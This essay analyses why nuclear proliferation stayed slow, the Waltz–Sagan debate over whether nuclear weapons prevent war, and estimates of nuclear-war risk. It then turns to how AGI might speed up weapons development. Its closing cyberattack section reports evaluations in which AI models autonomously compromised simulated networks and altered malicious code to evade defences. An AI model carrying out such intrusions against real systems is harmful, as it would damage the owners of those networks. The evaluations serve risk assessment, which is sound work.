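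Debs and Monteiro focus more on how the threat of an attack can stop a nuclear programme without an attack taking place. An enemy has reason to strike preventively if the strike would do it less harm than living with a new nuclear state. Attacking a weak state carries little risk, so the threat is believable, and the weak state may give up its programme without being attacked. A strong state can ignore the threat but usually has less need of nuclear weapons. To get the bomb, a state without allies therefore needs both a serious enemy and enough conventional strength to deter an attack on its programme, which is an unusual combination. This would explain why so few weak and frightened states have the bomb, although they would seem to need it most. Robison compared many countries and found that the risk of attack does rise as a state gets closer to the bomb and drops sharply once it has one.

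Most states have never wanted a bomb enough to need these restraints. Debs and Monteiro quote a Brazilian navy minister who thought a bomb would be "stupid" because Brazil had no threats. They also quote Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan, who said his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if its conventional forces were adequate. Pakistan faced a much stronger enemy in India and built the bomb.

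### India and Iraq

India obtained nuclear technology before most of the barriers to proliferation existed. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, began looking for foreign suppliers in the late 1940s. He signed an agreement with France in 1951 and told the British enough about it to make them worry about falling behind. In 1955, Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor on better terms than the French had offered. That July, while the Americans were arranging to set up another reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow and left Washington unsure what the Soviets had promised.

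Canada and the United States provided India with a larger reactor, called CIRUS, in a deal completed in 1956. Gheorghe reports that an American firm later contributed to the design of the reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a licence from its government. India refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards and never signed the NPT. It separated its first plutonium in 1964 and in 1974 tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. It had capable scientists, no ally that would guarantee its safety, and a hostile neighbour, China, that had tested its own bomb in 1964. No cartel limited what India could buy, because the Cold War rivals were outbidding each other instead of forming one.

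Iraq began its dedicated project later and faced many more obstacles. Before Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Saddam Hussein had only vague intentions and had put his best nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest. After the raid, he released Jafar and put him in charge of a real weapons programme. The scientists were angry about the attack and worked well at first. Iraq had signed the NPT, but it hid its new enrichment work from the inspectors. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency, which was looking for a plan based on a reactor, reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq.

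In the mid-1980s, Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over Iraq's nuclear project. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first working machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was frightened. Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first run. Export controls had forced Iraq onto the black market, and Kamel's buyers were so conspicuous that foreign governments began to notice. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. The 1991 Gulf War ended the project. American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites, but Iraq's defeat let inspectors in to dismantle them.

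Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War began. Hymans replies that Iraq had the equipment to build one in a couple of years, but its staff were too exhausted and divided to do it. If Miller is right, Iraq failed to get a bomb largely because Saddam decided to invade Kuwait.

### Which brakes mattered most

Scholars rank the causes differently partly because they are explaining different stages of the process. Gheorghe assumes that some states want the bomb, asks how they get the technology, and concludes that the suppliers' cartel made the main difference. Hymans asks why states that have already committed themselves to building a bomb fail. Debs and Monteiro study the earlier decision to seek one, and emphasise enemies, allies and the threat of attack. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) considers two motives besides security: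 the interests of domestic groups such as nuclear scientists and the armed forces, and the prestige or shame that states attach to the bomb. If those motives matter, even a safe state might want nuclear weapons, and a threatened one might refuse them.

Bleek's numbers give a rough breakdown. Of about 195 states, more than 160 never seriously explored a bomb, 14 or 15 explored one without launching a programme, and six or seven launched a programme without getting a bomb. By this count, most states without the bomb never got far enough for sanctions, sabotage or management failure to stop them. This does not prove that most states felt safe, since many were too poor or too small to consider a bomb, and some may have dismissed the idea early because of the likely punishment.

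The timing does not help much either, because each explanation predicts a slowdown in the 1970s. The NPT came into force in 1970, the suppliers began to cooperate in 1975, the United States tightened its export law in 1978, and by then most of the states seeking the bomb were in the developing world. With only 16 or 17 programmes to compare, nobody can separate the effects of these changes with much confidence. Miller suggests that predictions of rapid proliferation failed partly because the fear of it led governments to create the controls that prevented it.

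The strongest evidence against a single explanation is that different factors stopped different states. Scarce material cannot explain why West Germany and Japan did not build a bomb, and an alliance cannot explain why Libya did not. The factors also reinforced each other. Export controls gave inspectors and spies more time to detect weapons programs, and poor management within those programs gave them even more.

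### Why no terrorist group has the bomb

No terrorist group is known to have had a nuclear weapon, most likely because bomb material is so hard to get. To make it, a group would need a reactor and a reprocessing plant, or an enrichment plant, and would have to run these facilities for years without a friendly government noticing or a hostile one attacking. Iraq failed even with a state's budget, its own territory and hundreds of specialists. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a great deal of money and some trained scientists, looked for uranium on a sheep station in Australia but ended up using nerve gas instead.

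A group could instead steal the material. Police have caught thieves and smugglers with weapons-usable uranium and plutonium several times since the Soviet Union broke up, but in quantities too small for a bomb. One of the largest known seizures, in Prague in 1994, was of about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly a tenth of the amount the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. Complete warheads would be harder to steal, and many have locks that prevent unauthorised use.

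The remaining route is a gift or sale from a nuclear state. A government that gave terrorists a bomb would lose control over the target but keep much of the blame, since investigators might trace the material by its composition. Khan's customers were all governments. Terrorists may also have made fewer serious attempts to get a bomb than people assume, because guns and ordinary explosives are much easier to get. The lack of a terrorist bomb is therefore weak evidence about motive, since hardly anyone has been in a position to choose whether to use one.

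### The nuclear order in late 2026

The number of nuclear states has not changed for two decades, but their arsenals have begun to grow. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That total is less than a fifth of the Cold War peak. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for possible use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 4,012 were deployed. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

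The NPT's members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they again failed to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also each broke down over a single regional dispute. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear technology. A failed conference doesn't release any member from the treaty, and the treaty survived the two earlier failures without any new state acquiring nuclear weapons. But three failures in a row suggest that members would find it difficult to strengthen the rules.

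Iran is the most urgent test. Israeli and American aircraft bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. Shortly before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In the months afterwards, IAEA inspectors could not check where the material was. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates predicted that Iran would have the bomb by 2000, and officials later changed the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015. Iran missed every date, which fits Hymans's argument about management, although sabotage, diplomacy and perhaps Iran's own caution also played a part. The bombing may have ended the programme or, as in Iraq after 1981, given its scientists a stronger reason to finish it.

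Some American allies are also talking about nuclear weapons more openly than they have for decades, because they doubt that Washington would defend them. Polls in South Korea regularly find about 70 per cent support for a national bomb. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should consider options related to nuclear weapons. But this talk is still far from a weapons programme. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, a study from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, notes that South Korea has no enrichment or reprocessing plants and that its 2015 agreement with the United States makes them hard to build. That may be getting easier, since Washington said in November 2025 that it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

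More states may soon be able to make bomb material for reasons unrelated to weapons. Russia has over 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment plants as insurance against fuel shortages. It stresses that having such a plant does not mean a country is seeking a bomb. But a country that makes its own fuel is closer to a weapon and less vulnerable to a cut in supplies.

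Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase as power spreads among several rival states, because they will find it harder to police the market together. Kennedy's mistaken forecast is a reason for caution about this one, but several of the conditions that helped prove him wrong are weaker than they were in the 1990s.

### The seven brakes

Each brake relied on a condition that may not hold for another weapon:

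1. Scarce material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes plants that are difficult to build and, except for centrifuges, difficult to hide.
2. Cost and organisational skill. A programme needs years of cooperation among many specialists, which money and threats cannot easily buy.
3. The NPT and inspections. Most states promised not to build the bomb, and inspectors had physical material to count.
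4. Export controls. Only a few countries sold the key technology, and after 1975 the main suppliers were willing to restrict it.
5. Alliance guarantees. A stronger state offered protection that its allies believed in and feared to lose.
6. Sanctions, sabotage and military strikes. Programmes took long enough for opponents to notice them, and the states behind them had trade and territory to lose.
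7. Weak demand. Most governments saw no threat serious enough to justify the expense and danger of a nuclear programme.

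## Did the spread of nuclear weapons make war more or less likely?

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons themselves have kept the peace since 1945. Waltz thought that their slow spread would make war less likely. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues the opposite in *More Will Be Worse*, which grew out of a 1994 article. Anyone who expects deterrence to hold in a world of many weapons of mass destruction has to rely on something like Waltz's argument, so the conditions under which it holds are important.

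### Why Waltz expected caution

Waltz argued that a country can fight a conventional war knowing that even defeat will do it only limited harm, but cannot know this when it attacks a nuclear state. The closer the attacker comes to winning, the more reason the loser has to use nuclear weapons. An attacker can therefore safely hope only for small gains, which are rarely worth a war. Waltz contrasted Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War expecting an easy victory, with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who acted carefully in the Cuban missile crisis.

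Nuclear weapons also make conquest less useful. A state that relies on its army wants extra territory as a buffer, and states have started many wars in search of security. A state that can destroy an invader's cities doesn't need the buffer. Its threat to do so is easy to believe, because a country usually cares more about keeping its own land than its neighbour cares about taking it.

Relative strength matters less too, which removes a common cause of miscalculation. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, and one of them had to be wrong. Leaders who face nuclear weapons do not need such fine estimates, because the prospect of losing either one city or ten should stop them. Better weapons on the other side make little difference, because an old missile can still destroy a city. Older battleships, by contrast, became obsolete when Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, because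 battleships fight each other.

Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons make almost any government cautious, whatever its character. Even Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, the usual examples of rulers nobody should trust with a bomb, backed down when foreign retaliation threatened their hold on power. His argument assumes only that leaders are unwilling to run catastrophic risks, not that they are very rational.

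Deterrence has other conditions. A state must appear able to strike back after a nuclear attack. Its weapons must be able to survive without the state having to launch them at the first, possibly false, alarm. Nobody must be able to set them off by accident or without permission. Waltz thought even a poor country could easily meet these conditions. For example, it might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and no enemy could be sure of destroying every real one. In 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

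The spread must also be gradual, so that governments have time to learn what the weapons can and cannot do for them. Waltz also credited the peace only partly to nuclear weapons, and partly to bipolarity, the division of power between two superpowers, because each knew whom to fear. With many great powers, he thought, leaders misjudge both their enemies and their allies. He expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stay so far ahead that new nuclear states would do little to change the bipolar balance.

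He accepted that a small nuclear state might one day fire some of its weapons, but thought the great powers would stay out and "the world will not end". He was optimistic about avoiding a general war, but that outcome could still include the loss of a few cities.

### Sagan's reply

Sagan agrees that governments do not want nuclear war, but he argues that the people who handle the weapons mostly work in large military organisations, which follow fixed routines, compete for money and hide their mistakes. He tests his argument mainly on the United States because civilian control of the military is unusually strong there. If these problems appear in the United States, they should be worse in countries with weaker control.

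He argues that officers tend to favour preventive war. They expect war sooner or later, prefer to attack on their own terms, and leave the aftermath to politicians. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, warned that waiting would leave American survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". The next year the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons. President Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with such a victory, which would leave the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined, starving and without a government. In Pakistan, where the army has often governed, there may be no civilian leader to challenge officers in this way. Its military-led government attacked India in 1965, before an expected Indian build-up was complete.

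Armed services are also slow to protect their nuclear forces. The US Navy's leaders did not want missile submarines, now the hardest American nuclear weapons to destroy, because they feared losing money for traditional programmes. Even submariners thought their job was to sink ships. Supporters of the missile needed help from a committee of civilians. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s.

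Routines can make even a well-hidden force vulnerable. In the 1970s the Soviet navy put up a sign telling fishermen not to anchor near a secret underwater cable. An American submarine crew found the cable, tapped it and learned the patrol plans of Soviet missile submarines.

Sagan's argument about accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some technologies will eventually fail however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make these systems harder to understand. New nuclear states may also have neighbours only minutes away by missile, and cruder bombs. United Nations inspectors judged one Iraqi design so unstable that they feared it might explode if it fell off a desk.

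Political turmoil adds to the danger. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised officers to launch chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. In the same war, American bombs blew up an ammunition bunker with such force that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

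Sagan later added the risk of theft to his case, arguing in Sagan and Waltz's *The Great Debate* that more nuclear states and more weapons would give terrorists more chances to steal or buy one. Waltz had used the fear of terrorists to support his own case, arguing that if a gang could hide a bomb, so could a state. But a weapon small enough to hide is also easier to steal, so the small size that helps a small state survive an attack also makes its arsenal harder to guard.

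### Answers and rejoinders

Waltz doubted that soldiers are keener on war than civilians, because soldiers dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. Sagan accepts this for many crises. In November 1950, for example, President Truman's military and civilian advisers both opposed using the atomic bomb in Korea. But Sagan thinks soldiers are more likely than civilians to favor preventive war, and the American records support him.

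Waltz asked whom the rival factions in a civil war would aim their nuclear weapons at. Sagan replied that troops fighting over a base could set off a weapon by accident, without aiming it at anyone. Waltz also blamed decades of "fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers building far more warheads than he thought deterrence required. Sagan answered that fuzzy thinking could just as easily leave a state with too little protection for its weapons.

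Sagan's evidence about preventive war and vulnerable arsenals is mixed, because the dangers he describes did not lead to an attack. Civilian leaders overruled the American generals who favored preventive war, and the Soviet leadership did not approve a plan to strike China in 1969. No one attacked China's nuclear forces during the many years when they were vulnerable, which fits Waltz's claim that a small doubt about success is enough to deter. Waltz's argument is weaker on accidents, which can happen even if every leader fears war.

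Wars can also start without an attacker whom someone could have deterred. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate, points out that Britain and Germany went to war in 1939 because each hoped the other would back down over Poland. Two nuclear states may likewise stand firm if each believes that fear will make the other give way. The side more willing to risk disaster then has the advantage, so deterrence rewards recklessness as well as caution. In 1962 the American government accepted a confrontation over Cuba even though it knew that general war might follow.

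*Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) adds that the better theory is not necessarily the better guide to policy. If Waltz's theory is right about nine out of ten rivalries, it is good by the standards of social science, but the tenth rivalry could still lead to nuclear war.

### Three near misses

The Cuban missile crisis produced several dangerous incidents. On 28 October 1962, American air defence headquarters received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned that a radar operator had put a test tape into the system only after nothing exploded. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. According to Sagan, someone later altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders. The armed forces changed few procedures after the crisis and repeated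 some risky operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

The day before the false alarm, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

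On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

Sagan thinks incidents like these show that the superpowers were lucky. An optimist can reply that each time a person noticed the mistake or hesitated, as we would expect of people afraid of nuclear war. False alarms were fairly common, but we can't tell from the record how often one would lead to war. Even if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate.

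### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons might prevent large wars while encouraging small ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this stability-instability paradox in 1965. If two states are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, a border raid is unlikely to lead to one, so raids become more attractive.

Another version of the argument depends on the danger of nuclear escalation instead of safety from it. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) draws it from a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which a state that uses more conventional force is more likely to win if the war stays limited, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. Suppose Pakistan seizes a few mountain posts from India. If neither country had nuclear weapons, India could respond with its larger army. When both have them, a full invasion might lead to nuclear war,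 so India holds back and Pakistan can try an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

The level of nuclear risk has no simple effect on conventional war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which strong incentives to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduce the chance of conventional war. A government could make small wars rarer by making its nuclear forces more dangerous, but any nuclear war that followed would be far more destructive than the small wars it had avoided.

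The main case is India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Waltz wrote in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (2010) that the tests had secured a long peace and that nuclear states had "never fought one another". Sagan answered in *Sagan Responds* with the Kargil War of 1999, in which more than a thousand soldiers died after Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-controlled Kashmir. He argued that Pakistan's generals had seen their new weapons as a shield. Gerchicoff's *Restraining Kargil* (2013) credits the same weapons with keeping the conflict from becoming a full-scale war. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published by War on the Rocks, disputes that the weapons encouraged the attack at all.

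India's motives for not sending troops across the line that divides Kashmir are hard to establish. Its army chief said the reason was concern for world opinion. One scholar quoted by Bailo and Goldsmith accepts that explanation, but another rejects it and infers that India feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

The two countries fought again in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and the two sides fought for four days with drones, missiles, aircraft and artillery. India hit air bases well inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that manages the country's nuclear forces. The Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body in charge of nuclear weapons,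 but the defence minister denied it. A ceasefire began on 10 May.

Waltz once said that India and Pakistan could "no longer fight even a conventional war over Kashmir" (quoted in *Rationality and Nuclear Weapons*, Georgetown Journal of International Affairs). The fighting of 1999 and 2025 shows that he was too confident. But both conflicts stayed limited, and his 1981 argument made an exception for disputed land, which he thought nuclear threats could not protect. Many future nuclear rivals might also have territorial disputes.

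### What the statistics show

Statistical studies usually treat each pair of states in each year as one observation. They compare how often pairs fight when both, one or neither has nuclear weapons, while adjusting for other influences. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found much lower odds of war when both states had nuclear weapons and higher odds when only one did. Pairs of nuclear states also took more risks in small disputes, as the paradox predicts.

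Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the data with methods they considered more suitable and found no support for most of these findings. Earlier results had implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) traced this effect to a computational error and, after correcting it, found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war. The apparent increase in small conflicts also disappeared once they accounted for how often the two states had fought before they had the bomb.

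A statistically insignificant result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect, especially with so few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, which supply about 0.2 per cent of the observations. Twenty-five of those pairs had no conflict, and some, such as Britain and France, were allies. The comparison group includes many pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that were unlikely to fight with or without nuclear weapons. A single disputed classification, such as whether Kargil counts as a war, can greatly affect the result.

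To get a better comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control on three pairs of nuclear rivals: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each, they combined data from several other pairs of countries into an artificial pair that resembled the real one before both sides had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the real pair fought more than the artificial one afterwards. Only one of the three fitted the general prediction that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict.

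The evidence is also mixed when only one side has the bomb. Bell and Miller found more small conflicts, but not more wars, in these pairs, which they attributed to new nuclear states widening their interests and quarrelling with countries they had not fought before. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed their data and found that their result depended heavily on the method. The finding that other states are less likely to target a nuclear state in a military dispute held up better. Similarly, Beardsley and Asal found in *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009) that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence in international crises between 1945 and 2000, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

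Some fighting may also be missing from these counts. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) argues that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflicts. Rivals that look peaceful in data on direct clashes may have moved their fighting to other countries, as the superpowers did during the Cold War when they armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan.

The statistics therefore give some support to Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons deter attacks on the states that have them, but not to his claim that war between such states nearly disappears. They cannot measure the risk of nuclear war, because no two nuclear states have fought one.

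### How likely is nuclear war each year?

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, tried to estimate that risk in another way in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), by breaking the path to war into steps. He counted one crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in about fifty years, or 2 per cent a year. He guessed that such a crisis would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that this would have a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the three gives a yearly risk of full-scale war of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent.

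In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 specialists, who on average saw a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Most expected any attack to come from terrorists. No attack occurred in those ten years. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* reports experts' estimates of a narrower risk, that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The table converts the answers to yearly rates.

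| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Experts in the same survey | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 3.4% |

The highest figure is 170 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different events, since a single terrorist bomb would count in the last row but not in the first. The rest is mostly disagreement about numbers that nobody can observe, such as the chance that a crisis escalates out of control. If a crisis like the Cuban one happened once every fifty years, Kennedy's odds for it would give a yearly risk of about 0.7 to 1 per cent.

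A yearly risk of 1 per cent is therefore plausible for nuclear war of any kind but probably too high for a war that reaches Bostrom's threshold of devastation. The nuclear era may have carried less risk of such a war than its near misses suggest. If so, a world of many weapons of mass destruction could be more dangerous than the nuclear era even if its yearly risk of such devastation were below 1 per cent.

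### What eighty years of peace can prove

The long peace is better evidence against a high yearly risk of nuclear war than against a small one. At a yearly risk of 5 per cent, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years, compared with 45 per cent at a risk of 1 per cent and about 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. They would need about 330 years without a nuclear war to favour it by twenty to one.

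Those figures were calculated as if conditions had stayed the same, but the number of nuclear states rose from one to nine, the Cold War ended, and warning systems and safety devices improved. Eighty years without nuclear war under those conditions are even weaker evidence about a world with a hundred armed actors. The record may also be biased, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to study it.

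It is just as hard to show that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. The great powers fought two general wars between 1900 and 1945. At that rate, the chance of going eighty years without another would be about 3 per cent, which suggests that something important changed in 1945. But if the count starts in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon, there were two such wars in 130 years, and the chance of an eighty-year gap is about 29 per cent. Even if something did change, the bomb may not have been the only cause. Waltz himself thought that the balance between two superpowers was part of the reason. The peace has since outlasted the Soviet Union by more than three decades, which makes the bomb a more likely explanation than it seemed when he wrote in 1981.

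## Why might AGI bring several new weapons instead of one?

Waltz was optimistic about a single weapon that spread slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several new weapons to appear quickly, because they think AI could produce a century of technological progress in about ten years. That forecast depends on how much AI would add to the world's research.

### A century in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. The amount of work AI systems can do grows much faster, because companies keep buying more computers and finding ways to do the same work with less computing. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year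 as the year before. Although this growth makes little difference to science while AI can do only a small part of a researcher's job, it would make an enormous difference once AI systems did as much research as all human researchers combined, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades.

To work out the effect on technology, they use a model from growth economics:

g = αS^0.75 / A^2.4

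where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is the amount of research effort, A is the level that technology has already reached, and α is a constant. The two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so a hundred times as much research produces only about thirty times as much progress. The easy discoveries also come first, so each further advance takes more effort. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold, while the pace of progress stayed roughly the same.

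In the model, technology now grows by 1.25 per cent a year, so fitting a century of progress into a decade would require growth of 12.5 per cent a year. Research effort would have to jump by a factor of about 21.5 at the start, then grow by 40 per cent a year to offset the increasing difficulty of discovery. Over ten years, that growth would multiply effort by another 29, for a total rise of about 600-fold, or close to a doubling every year.

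Even the conservative case gives far more progress than that. In it, AI catches up with human researchers only after power shortages have stopped companies from training larger systems. Over the next ten years, better algorithms still make AI 10,000 times more efficient, and companies run it on 1,000 times as much hardware. AI research effort therefore grows by a factor of 10 million, or about fivefold a year, and the model gives more than three hundred years of progress in that decade.

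This calculation counts only thought, but researchers also need laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving physical labour and equipment a 30 per cent share in research and assuming that neither grows. The required increase is then about 7,400-fold by the same arithmetic, and they allow for 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in their conservative case. They also expect AI to make better use of scarce laboratories. If one experiment were holding up a whole field, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing it and analysing the results. Simulations could replace other experiments.

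Some experiments, however, have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more thinking can't make a patient respond to a drug sooner. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technology growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent. A century of progress in a decade would take 15 per cent a year, but the model leaves out the growing difficulty of discovery, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". Growth would also reach 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. If research effort climbed steadily over those ten years, growth would average about 10.6 per cent, which amounts to some seventy years of progress. That would still be a huge acceleration, but it lacks the large safety margin of the main calculation.

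Even a full century of progress might include few new weapons. The model measures technology by economic productivity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine and particle physics made none. This supports their estimate of average progress but weakens the link to weapons, because most weapons depend on biology, chemistry or manufacturing. Between 1925 and 2025, scientists developed nuclear weapons, nerve agents and mass-produced germ weapons. Of these, only nuclear weapons could clearly cause devastation on Bostrom's scale. At that rate, another century of progress would add one more such weapon, or perhaps two.

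The best measurements of the pace so far cover only the first step, in which AI speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

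A doubling is strong evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. That process would sustain itself only if each round of improvement led to another at least as large, and MacAskill and Moorhouse gave this roughly an even chance. METR's finding should raise that estimate somewhat, but much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and none of it concerns the laboratories and factories that would have to develop most new weapons.

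### The candidate weapons

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, complains that if writers may credit AGI with any power physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. A more useful question is what AI would supply for each weapon and what would still be scarce.

| Weapon | What AI would add | What would still be scarce | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
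| Cyberattack on vital systems | Skilled attackers in large numbers | Access to well-defended systems, and ways to do lasting physical damage | Exists, but has never killed on a large scale |
| Autonomous drone swarms | Piloting, target recognition and coordination | Factories, batteries and explosives | Small drones exist, large autonomous swarms are near, and insect-sized ones are conjecture |
| Engineered pathogens | Biological expertise | Laboratory skill, testing and production | Altered pathogens exist, but experts disagree about designed pandemics |
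| Mirror bacteria | Faster research | Many laboratory steps that nobody has completed | Conjecture |
| Far larger nuclear arsenals | Automated industry | Uranium, enrichment plants and reactors | Warheads exist, but the scale is conjecture |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Designs for the machines | The machines themselves | Conjecture |

### Cyberattack

AI can practise attacking software without a laboratory, and its skill has grown quickly. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges. A year earlier, no model could complete any. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview also took over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step task that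 would take a human professional about 20 hours.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm, so the result may not hold for well-protected targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, gives similar evidence. Leading AI systems exploited real flaws in web software, moved through simulated company networks, and altered their malicious code to get past a computer's defences. They also found flaws that the test's designers had not included.

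Power grids and waterworks are harder to attack because the intruder has to reach the computers that run the machinery. In AISI's April tests, Mythos failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial plant because it got stuck in the office network. That result may already be out of date, since the technology website Tech Jack Solutions mentions a completed industrial-control test in May. The site also cites an AISI estimate that autonomous hacking ability doubles about every 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year.

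No cyberattack has yet come close to killing on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. To cause mass deaths, an attacker would probably have to cut off power, water or food supplies across a large area for weeks, which would mean wrecking equipment faster than engineers can replace it.

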